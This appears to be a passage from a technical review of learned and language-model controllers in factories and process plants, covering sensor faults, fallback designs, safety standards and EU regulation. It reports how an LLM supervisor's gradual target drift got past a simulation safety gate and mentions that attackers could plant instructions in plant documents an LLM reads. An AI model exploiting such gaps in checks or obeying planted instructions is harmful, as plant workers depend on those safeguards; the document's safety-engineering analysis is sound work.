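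The switch itself can also disturb the plant. Suppose the learned controller has set the inflow to 0.30 cubic metres per minute and the level is 10 centimetres below the setpoint. With a gain of 0.5, the proportional term supplies only 0.05. If the integral term starts at zero, the inflow drops at once from 0.30 to 0.05. To avoid the jump, the software sets the integral term at the moment of handover to

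I = u − Kp·e

which is 0.25 here. This calculation requires a correct level reading too.

An operator can use information that the controllers lack, such as what is visible inside the tank. But operators need time to understand the situation, and those who rarely control the process by hand may be slow at it. An alarm that identifies the suspect sensor helps them.

If none of these options is safe, the plant has to stop.

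### Choosing exit states in advance

For robots, the OPC Foundation defines a safe state as one free of hazards. It describes a protective stop as an interruption that ends motion but keeps the program's place, so that the robot can restart easily. For an arm moving through empty space, the stop usually produces the safe state. Other machines are more dangerous when they stop halfway, as these examples show:

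| Situation when the sensor fails | Suitable exit | Danger of simply switching off |
|---|---|---|
| An empty gripper moves above a bin | Stop in place | Usually none |
| The gripper is carrying a heavy part | Stop with the gripper closed | A gripper without power may drop the part |
| A soldering iron is touching a circuit board | Lift the iron, then stop | The hot tip burns the board |
| A pump is filling a tank | Close the inlet | Liquid may still flow in through an open valve |
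| A reactor is producing heat | Shut off the reactants and keep cooling | Without coolant, the temperature rises |

The movement to a safe state must not depend on the failed sensor. If the camera image goes black, for instance, a robot arm can lift a soldering iron using its joint encoders, but it can't rely on a policy that uses the camera image to choose a safe movement.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, calls for exit states that engineers have approved in advance. Many plants already have some. PackML, a standard for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, define states such as holding and aborting. When a valve loses power or air, a spring moves it to its fail position. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking whether these existing states cover every action a robot can be in the middle of.

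Gill-Lakhowal's article is about withdrawing a robot's authorisation to act, which can happen when nothing is broken. Gill-Lakhowal proposes withdrawing authorisation at random points, comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motor or valve. This test would suit sensor faults equally well. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the same camera fault had different effects before and after the grasp, so testing at only one point in the task could miss the worst case.

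### The ENEOS distillation column

The best-known learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The main accounts are Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, and Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with plant staff. Yokogawa supplied the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage, so the available information comes from the operator and its supplier.

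The project began in August 2020. Sakura says that the team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment, rather than replacing PID or advanced process control where they worked well. In this column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible to reduce the column's steam use. Weather changes disturbed the balance, and attempts to automate the valves with conventional methods had failed.

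Yokogawa used FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. They then examined the controller's commands and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This protected the plant from a bad command as long as the operator recognised it as bad. It also let the staff see how the controller behaved on the real column, which no simulator reproduces perfectly.

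The controller set the valves itself around the clock for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and the product stayed within specification. A staff member told Yokogawa that several operators had phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of.

A more stable version went into service in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Over the following year it operated through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. It has been in routine use for more than four years. Plant staff say it keeps the level within 5% of the target, and they hope to reach 2%.

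Following the layered design, fixed rules limit the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can also switch the controller off and return to normal operation. For these two valves, that presumably means adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes again, since conventional automation had not worked. A fault at night or during an alarm elsewhere in the plant would then add to the operators' work.

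Neither account reports a test with a frozen, missing or false reading. Sakura says there have been no problems related to the model, but that might not cover a failed level transmitter. A column that has run for more than four years has probably had some sensor faults. A report from ENEOS on how the controller and its limits responded to them would be more useful than another year without incident.

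### Cooling trials with a rule-based fallback

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on faulty sensors and the return to a simpler controller. It describes earlier experiments by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The learned controller managed chillers, pumps and cooling towers like those many factories use.

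Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on the commands. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and the values of 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded a combination unless

μ + α·σ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and α was 1. For example, if the limit for the water temperature is 7.2°C and the networks predict 7.0°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, the controller rejects the settings. From the remaining combinations it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty.

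The 59 command constraints always held, but the other 24 held only if the predictions, which started from sensor readings, were right. Luo and colleagues found missing data, stuck sensors, sudden jumps and physically impossible values. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, and the software filled short gaps with earlier readings. The team found others only by watching the controller closely or after the system had removed it from control.

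Trane's rule-based controller ran the equipment by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could take over. Control returned to the rule-based controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible command. Either side could also switch off the learned controller manually, after which Trane had to flip the switch again. A wrong sensor reading may leave the learned controller with no permissible command, so some sensor faults that no check had identified could trigger the fallback.

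The trials also show how a learned controller can adapt to a badly calibrated sensor. The chillers' own temperature sensors read about 1.1°C higher than a main sensor further along the pipe. The controller learned to set the chillers to 8.3°C, which kept the main sensor's reading within its 7.2°C limit. This saved energy and was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if the chillers' sensors were the accurate ones, the water would be too warm even though every constraint appeared to be met.

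The learned controller and the rule-based one alternated daily for three months at each site. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it satisfied the constraints about as often as the rule-based one. Luo and colleagues could not test the safeguards one at a time, so the trials don't show how much each contributed.

### A load cell that detects jammed cables

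A simple sensor in a robot cell can compensate for what the cameras miss. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot on a motor production line at Neuromeka's factory in Pohang, South Korea. The robot picks up a motor, inserts three cables into holes in a circuit board and solders them. The gap between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres.

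In one robot that inserts and solders cables, learned controllers handle the grasp, the insertion and the alignment of the soldering iron. A conventional program sets the order of these steps, and fixed movements connect them. If a cable jams against the edge of a hole, the low-resolution camera images may not show it. A load cell under the motor measures the force, so the learned controller does not have to recognise the jam. When the force is too high, the robot pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again.

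The robot produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Of 324 insertions, 322 succeeded. The average cycle took 159 seconds, compared with 141 for experienced workers. Both failures occurred because the software registered a cable as fully inserted before it was, and the cable later came loose. The load cell could not detect the loose cables because a loosely seated cable causes no excessive force. Workers found the two cables during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

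A load cell would also limit the force if a camera froze during insertion, but it couldn't locate the hole. The robot might keep retrying in the same wrong place, so such a program also needs a maximum number of attempts and an exit when it reaches that limit.

Kim and colleagues tested their controllers and the VLA π0.5 on the same tasks with the same amount of training data. Their controllers succeeded in more than 99% of 150 trials on every task, and π0.5 was less successful. Splitting the work into small steps also makes a fallback easier to design, because the current step shows whether the robot is holding a cable or a hot iron when something goes wrong.

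### Simulating a command before using it

A monitor can also test a command in a simulation before the plant carries it out. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, did this for a language model that supervises a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes a target composition for the top product and another for the bottom product. An MPC controller then works out the flows, so the language model never moves a valve directly. Each proposal has to pass a gate:

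1. The gate copies the current state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed targets.
2. It compares the result with nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves.
3. If the simulation breaks a constraint, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last accepted targets. It records which constraint failed and by how much.
4. If it has never accepted a proposal, the run ends.

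Rosenthal first compared the language model without the gate to MPC with fixed targets. The measure was the 95th percentile of the absolute error in composition, added up over time. When the column had to reach its targets from an unusual starting point, the error was 59 with the language model and 162 without it. When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the language model raised the error from 0.38 to 3.90. A second language model also did worse than MPC at this task, though by a smaller factor.

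At one operating point, the language model began to treat the drifting composition as its new target in 6 of 10 runs. The gate reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it accepted the early steps of the drift because each was harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target was already wrong, and in one run the gate blocked the language model from returning to the correct target. Changing one line of the language model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs.

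In a larger test, the gate blocked 590 proposals, 534 of which involved targets exactly on a safety limit. The desired and maximum purity were both 99%, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. The gate replaced 318 proposals that had moved away from the specification. In 221 cases it blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target, which had no effect. The other 51 blocks each ended a run, including all 50 runs at one operating point. An engineer therefore has to choose the targets, the limits and the response to a blocked command together.

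The gate could copy the true state of the simulated column, but in a real plant it would have to start from sensor readings. Suppose a tank's transmitter is frozen at 1.98 metres while the true level is 3.5 metres, and the controller proposes an inflow that exceeds the outflow by 20 litres a minute. The gate predicts a level of 2.58 metres after half an hour and accepts the command, but the tank overflows after 25 minutes. Simulating a command protects against bad decisions based on accurate readings, but a false reading can cause an error in the gate as easily as in the controller.

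### Language models that propose a recovery

Other researchers use language models only after a fault has occurred. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, built a system of software agents that each do one part of an operator's job. A monitoring agent detects the fault without a language model. One language-model agent plans a route back to normal operation, and another chooses the commands. Both receive extracts from a database that describes the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. The system tests the commands in a simulation and checks them against fixed rules. If the commands fail, the system returns the reason and the language model tries again. If no commands pass within a set number of attempts or a time limit, a conventional safety fallback takes over. The design extends *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*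 (2025), which had no separate planning agent.

Vyas and colleagues tested two small language models on a simulated plant that mixes liquids from three tanks, with ten runs per fault. For a sensor fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in six. The main pump still worked, so the right response was to keep using it, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes switched to an unnecessary bypass. When told what was wrong, it corrected only a third of the runs that needed correction.

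The second test used a simulated reactor with fouled cooling surfaces, a weak pump or a nearly closed cooling valve. The language models could change the setpoints for temperature, level and inflow, while PID loops controlled the valves and pump. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. With the nearly closed valve, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs and GPT-4o-mini in four. A run that ended with the conventional fallback counted as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably make fewer planning errors.

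A typical run took 30 to 55 seconds, fast enough for a slowly filling tank but far too slow for a robot arm. The monitoring agent also identified the fault for the language models, so the experiment tested recovery from a known sensor fault, not fault detection. The simulation can check a recovery only for faults that someone has modelled.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues write that a language model is unnecessary if a few fixed rules cover the possible faults, since a lookup table is enough. They consider the model most useful when recovery depends on written plant knowledge that nobody has turned into rules. They also advise against ever letting it act without a check, and warn that an attacker could hide instructions in the plant documents it reads.

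### AI in safety functions

Many safety engineers would keep learned models out of the last layer of protection. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes this position in its title. One argument for it is that a light curtain fails safe when dirt covers it, because the receiver loses the beam and the machine stops. A neural network may instead mistake the image from a dirt-covered camera for an empty floor and let the machine keep going.

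A simple switch is also easier to verify than a learned detector, because it has few ways to fail and engineers can examine each of them. If a learned detector misses nobody in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one person in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. Retraining the network can change its behaviour, so the tests may have to be repeated.

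Learned protective sensing could address some weaknesses of conventional devices. A scanner that measures distance in a single plane can't distinguish a person from a trolley, and in a crowded cell it may stop the robot so often that workers bypass it. A learned monitor that recognises where people are could allow smaller protective zones and fewer interruptions, and it could detect an arm reaching over the scanner's beam.

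Kim and colleagues used such a monitor in the cable-insertion cell, which had no fence. A laser scanner in one corner measures the surroundings in 3D, and a neural network estimates ten times a second which parts of the space contain an obstacle. If more than 0.1% of the inner zone seems occupied, the robot stops. If an obstacle is only in the outer zone, which extends 30 to 60 centimetres beyond the table, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. The researchers trained the network on simulated obstacles. They also used less than eight minutes of real scans without people so that the network would not mistake cables and tools for intruders.

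Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Workers approached the cell to load material about every 12 to 15 minutes, or 20 to 26 times during the production run. Even if the monitor reacted correctly each time, the run alone would rule out only miss rates above roughly 12 to 15%. At the same rate of visits, 3,000 tests would take 600 to 750 hours.

The two positions are compatible if the learned monitor can slow or stop the machine but can't override a conventional device. If the monitor then misses a person, the cell is still as safe as it was without the monitor, and a false alarm only delays work. This no longer holds if the company removes a fence or shrinks a protective zone because it trusts the monitor. In the cable-insertion cell, the monitor partly replaced the fence, so if it missed a worker, only the joint speed limits and the arm's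 own collision stop would protect them.

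## What standards and law require

A manufacturer would have to show how rarely a monitor like the one in the cable-insertion cell fails in order to sell it as a protective device. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that rates protective functions. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, covers all kinds of electrical and programmable equipment. Process plants use a version called IEC 61511, and machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1.

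### Performance levels and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and machinery needs only the first three. The ratings count only dangerous failures, meaning those that leave a machine running when it should stop.

| Performance level | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
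|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3·10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3·10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Suppose a protective device has a single channel, i.e. one chain of sensor, logic and switch, and fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. Its failure rate λ is 0.02 per year, which corresponds to level c. If the device has two such channels and either one can stop the machine, both fail at a rate of roughly

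βλ + [(1 − DC)·λ]²·T

β is again the common-cause share, T is the number of years between full tests, and DC is the diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the device's automatic self-tests detect. With a β of 5%, ten years between tests and no self-tests, the dangerous failure rate is 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005 per year, or one in 200 years. If self-tests detect 90% of dangerous failures and stop the machine at once, the second term almost disappears, leaving nearly all of the remaining risk to common-cause failures, and the average time to a dangerous failure rises to about 960 years.

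Both two-channel versions fall in the range for level d. ISO 13849-1 uses tables instead of this rough formula and also sets rules for the structure. In Category 3, for example, no single fault may disable the safety function.

A high-level switch on a tank may have to act only once in several years, so engineers rate it by the probability that it fails when needed. This probability must be below 10% for SIL 1 and below 1% for SIL 2. If the switch fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and technicians test it once a year, a failure stays hidden for an average of six months. The switch is then out of order 1% of the time, which is right at the SIL 2 limit. Testing it every three months lowers this to 0.25%. The calculation assumes that each test leaves the switch working, but at Buncefield that did not happen.

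### A laser scanner with a dirty window

A safety laser scanner sends light pulses across the floor around a robot and times their reflections. Dust on its window absorbs some of the light, so the scanner might miss a person in dark trousers. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires that in this situation "the protective devices shall remain fully effective or give a stop command".

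IEC 61496, the product standard for such sensors, applies this principle by requiring the scanner to monitor its own window. Manufacturers usually do this with extra light beams that pass through the window. Typically, the scanner first warns staff that the window needs cleaning. Once it can no longer reliably detect the objects it is specified for, it has to switch off its outputs, which stops the robot. The outputs carry current only while the area is clear, so a cut cable also stops the robot.

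The scanner also has to detect a person early enough for the robot to stop before they reach it. Designers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes half a second to stop after detection, the person covers 80 centimetres, so the monitored area has to extend at least that far, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm.

The policies in the camera-fault experiments had no such self-test. However, the scanner's self-test reduces production time, and frequent stops for cleaning may tempt workers to bypass the scanner. ISO 14119 addresses this problem for door switches.

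### The 2025 robot standards

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete robot cells. The previous edition required level d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the responsible German committee, Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function and gives each a default level. These are some examples:

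| Safety function | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous functions | c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective device controls | d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less | d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose a different level after a more extensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard form a separate class and usually need only level b. The new edition also requires normal stops to be safe. For example, a stop must not release the load by accident.

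Both parts now have a clause on cybersecurity. Part 1 covers it only as far as it affects the safety of the robot.

Part 1 has no clause on AI or learned control. ISO defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator, which covers an arm whether its commands come from a fixed program or a trained policy. By default, the protective stop has to reach level d in both cases. A cell with a learned controller can therefore meet the standard without anyone certifying the policy, as long as the cell's safety functions don't depend on it. For a learned detector meant to protect people, Part 1 refers to general standards such as ISO 13849-1, which were written with conventional hardware and software in mind.

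### Why a trained network is hard to certify

Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out transistor, and use it in the formula above. Systematic failures have a fixed cause, such as a programming error, and happen again whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers try to prevent them with a detailed specification, reviews of the program and a test for each requirement.

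A network that overlooks a crouching worker in grey overalls fails systematically, but a reviewer can't find the line of code responsible. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, describes several reasons why the usual methods do not work well:

- Training data largely take the place of a specification, so testers have no complete list of requirements to check.
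- Engineers can't isolate one behaviour of the network and verify it separately.
- Tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs.
- Conditions change after installation, and a network that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

Operating experience alone can't replace these methods. Showing with 95% confidence that a device meets the limit for level d, which is one dangerous failure in a million hours, would take 3 million hours of operation without such a failure. That is about 340 years for one device, or more than three years for a hundred identical devices.

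ISO/IEC found that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. Its report TR 5469 therefore suggests grading each use of AI by how far existing standards can cover the technology and how much the AI affects the final system. A network that decides whether to stop a robot arm needs far more evidence than one that picks parts behind an independent light curtain. When engineers can't show compliance with existing standards directly, they divide the work into three stages (collecting data, learning from it and computing outputs) and set acceptance criteria for each.

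The measures that TR 5469 discusses largely match the layered control described earlier. They include switching to another system when a check detects a problem, a supervisor that keeps commands within safe limits, and redundant components of different designs. These measures reduce reliance on the network, but they do not establish the network's failure rate.

TR 5469 informs developers but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project description from DIN, the German standards body. Developers are meant to use it with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period for a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026.

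### The EU Machinery Regulation

Unlike standards, which are normally voluntary, the EU's Machinery Regulation is binding. From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive and applies to new machines on the EU market. Several of its requirements affect a controller with a failed sensor, including that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation and that the machine must not drop or eject a piece it is holding. A camera blackout can make a learned controller drop its load, so a manufacturer would have to prevent such drops from endangering anyone, for example with a gripper that stays closed until a separate check allows it to open.

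The European Union added rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not cause such a machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. For a robot arm, fixed limits on its range can enforce the movement space even if the camera image freezes.

Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software. The section on corruption fits an intruder who alters a program better than a person who tapes over a lens. Taping over a lens falls more naturally under the general duties to withstand external influences and to allow for foreseeable misuse.

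Self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. These records could fill some gaps in accident statistics, but the manufacturer has to provide them only to an authority that needs to check the machine's conformity, not to researchers.

According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers of ordinary protective sensors can assess their own products if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption of compliance. The robot standards gained this status in September 2026, but only under the old directive, so they will presumably need a new listing under the Regulation.

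It is unclear whether a network "evolves" if its parameters stay fixed after training, and the Regulation's definitions do not include the term. If such networks count, the rule covers most of the detectors that manufacturers are likely to sell. Otherwise, a learned person detector with fixed parameters could avoid the compulsory outside assessment, although it is just as hard to verify.

Industry associations had asked for more time in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warning that authorities might interpret the new provisions differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the request, the associations wanted at least 24 months between the Commission's official guidance and compulsory outside assessment of AI systems. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation*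 (2026) added that standards for the cybersecurity provisions would arrive too late. The July 2026 amendment nevertheless left the start date unchanged.

A factory that retrains a policy may also take on a manufacturer's legal duties. These fall on anyone who makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require, for instance, new protective devices and changes to the safety control system. Retraining for blackouts could qualify if it made the arm hit its surroundings more often, as it did in some of Suh and colleagues' tests, and the cell then needed more protection.

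### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets further rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15, the provision closest to the problem of a failed sensor, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this.

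The AI Act was originally going to apply these rules directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' governments. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on robustness, quality management, logs and the reporting of serious incidents.

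Supporters of the change wanted to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. A machinery rule can also cover stopping distances and protective zones in more detail than a general AI law can. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

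Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the ETUC's objections in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, arguing that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards developed under the Act, but they note that a standard can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure.

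The Machinery Regulation's own rules on recording safety decisions partly address this objection. They apply from January 2027, although they might not help if the forklift's network does not count as self-evolving. The delay is also shorter than it seems, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in all regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Keeping machinery under the Act would therefore not have brought these safeguards into force any earlier.

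The unions' concern about the content of the new rules is harder to dismiss, because the AI Act's requirements will not automatically apply to machinery if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker rules. The temporary standards also offer little so far. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

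Most learned controllers that only move parts would probably have fallen outside the high-risk rules anyway. In the Omnibus, the European Union clarified that AI intended solely for automation or performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. The definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people, which could cover a policy that drives an arm into a worker. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product, and most robot cells don't need that assessment.

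### The United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no regulation specifically for industrial robots. Its technical manual gives guidance on robot hazards and safeguards, and its inspectors enforce general rules on machine guarding and on locking out power during maintenance. Employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The US version of ISO 10218 is R15.06 (Automation World, *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, 2025). R15.06 is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised.

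OSHA's process safety rule is binding on plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to inspect and test sensors, alarms and interlocks, whether the controller is learned or classical.

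## Learned and classical controllers tested on the same faults

Finding out whether learned or classical controllers cope better with a bad sensor requires testing both on the same system with the same fault. The safety rules for robots and plants don't settle the question because they apply to both kinds of controller. Most of the direct comparisons below come from simulated aircraft and drones, and none includes a frozen sensor.

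### Noisy readings

An early comparison favoured the learned controller. Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020), in *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*, simulated the six fuel tanks of a C-130 cargo plane. The controllers opened and closed valves to keep the plane balanced while one tank leaked. The imbalance was

D = |3(T1 − T4) + 2(T2 − T3) + (TLA − TRA)|

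where each T is the level in one tank, from 0 to 100. In the hardest test, the readings had 5% noise and each controller could examine only half of the possible valve settings at each step. The imbalance peaked at 148 on average with MPC and at 75 with reinforcement learning. Added up over the whole trial, it was 1,973 and 722.

The MPC looked only one step ahead and relied on the latest readings. When the tanks are full, 5% noise in each reading gives the calculated imbalance a standard error of about 26. The learning controller stored estimates of how good each action was and changed them only slightly after each new calculation, so random errors largely averaged out. Filtering the readings with a Kalman filter before they reached the MPC would have done similar averaging, but Ahmed and colleagues don't describe one. The limit on valve settings also hurt the MPC more, although a computer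 could easily check all 64 settings. Both controllers had a correct model of the leak, so the test mainly compared how they handled noise and limited computing.

In *Learning to Fly*, Jamwal and Chebrolu (2026) simulated a drone that has to keep a target centred in its camera image and at a set distance. They compared two learned policies with two classical controllers, which calculate thrust and rotation from fixed formulas. One classical controller only centred the target, while the other also regulated the distance.

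The researchers then added random errors to the target's measured position and distance. The position error had a standard deviation of a fifth of the image's width. They had not trained or tuned any of the controllers with this noise. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the second and third.

| Controller | Reward, clean readings | Reward lost to noise | Reward with noise | Flights completed with noise |
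|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, ordinary training | 89.4 | 27.1% | 65.2 | 97.3% |
| Learned, gradually harder targets | 87.4 | 25.4% | 65.2 | 97.2% |
| Classical, centring only | 99.4 | 36.6% | 63.0 | 86.7% |
| Classical, centring and distance | 102.1 | 39.1% | 62.2 | 85.1% |

The learned policies lost 25 to 27% of their reward and the classical controllers lost 37 to 39%. The classical controllers started from higher scores, though, so all four ended up within about three points of one another with noise.

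The difference in crashes is more convincing. About 3% of flights failed early with the learned policies, compared with 13 to 15% with the classical controllers. Each figure is based on 1,000 flights, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Jamwal and Chebrolu do not give the classical controllers' completion rate with a still target and clean readings, so some of these crashes may have had another cause. The high clean scores suggest that few did.

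The classical controllers may also have lacked the smoothing that engineers usually apply to speed estimates, since Jamwal and Chebrolu describe none. These controllers estimate the target's speed by dividing the difference between two consecutive readings by the time step. If the errors in the readings are independent, the difference has a random error 1.4 times that of a single reading, and dividing it by a short time step produces a large error in the estimated speed.

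In another test, the target readings disappeared at random in 20% of time steps, and no controller's reward changed by more than 2%. The classical controllers have a rule to ignore the target while it is not visible and only keep the drone stable. Fewer than one in a hundred outages would last longer than three steps, so the result does not extend to a camera that stays dark.

### Balancing a ball with more sensors

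A learned controller can beat a classical one simply because it has more information. Liu and Huang (2025) examined this in *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID*, using a simulation of a ball on a beam. One end of the beam is on a pivot, and a drone holds the other end by a rope. The drone has to fly up and down to roll the ball to a target position and keep it there.

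The PID controller calculates a change in the drone's vertical speed:

a = Kp·[e′ + (Δt/Ti)·e + (Td/Δt)·e″]

Here, e is the ball's distance from the target, e′ is the change in e since the last time step, e″ is the change in e′, and Δt is the length of a time step. Kp, Ti and Td are constants that an engineer tunes. The learned policy received e, e′, e″ and five other inputs: the ball's speed, the beam's angle, the beam's rotation speed, the drone's vertical speed and the policy's own last command.

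With all eight inputs, the learned policy brought the ball to within 1 centimetre of the target in all 1,000 test episodes. PID oscillated unless the researchers limited the drone's speed. They then trained new policies that received only PID's three inputs and had the same speed limits. The table shows the success rates, with the standard deviation across five training runs for the learned policies.

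| Speed limit | PID | Learned, same three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres per second | 100% | 90% ± 18 |
| 0.3 metres per second | 61% | 36% ± 15 |
| 0.5 metres per second | 14% | 7% ± 3 |

Given identical inputs, PID had a higher success rate than the learned policies at every speed limit. The difference at the lowest limit could be due to chance, because the learned policies varied so much between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation at the other two limits.

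Liu and Huang conclude that the learned controller did better because it had more information, not because it was better tuned or could represent nonlinear rules. The experiment clearly shows that the extra inputs helped, but it is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. A neural network can represent the PID formula almost exactly, so the best possible policy with these three inputs would do at least as well as PID, and the training failed to find it. They also didn't give the extra inputs to a classical controller, and a formula that weights all eight values might have matched the learned policy.

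A controller that owes its advantage to extra sensors may lose that advantage when one of them fails. This is an inference, because Liu and Huang tested no sensor faults. Several of the eight inputs come from the same measurement of the ball, and the drone needs its vertical speed under either controller, so the main addition is a sensor for the beam's angle. If each sensor is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, at least one of two sensors is faulty about 2% of the time, and at least one of three about 3%. The additional sensor could also help when another one fails, but only if the controller has learned to manage without the missing reading, for example through modality dropout, or if an estimator can supply a substitute.

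The target-following drone's success depended heavily on which measurements its policy was trained with. Jamwal and Chebrolu trained one policy without the distance reading, and it completed 98.7% of its flights, slightly more than the full version's 97.1%. A policy trained without measurements of the drone's own motion and tilt completed only 4.4%.

### A cable robot without a position estimate

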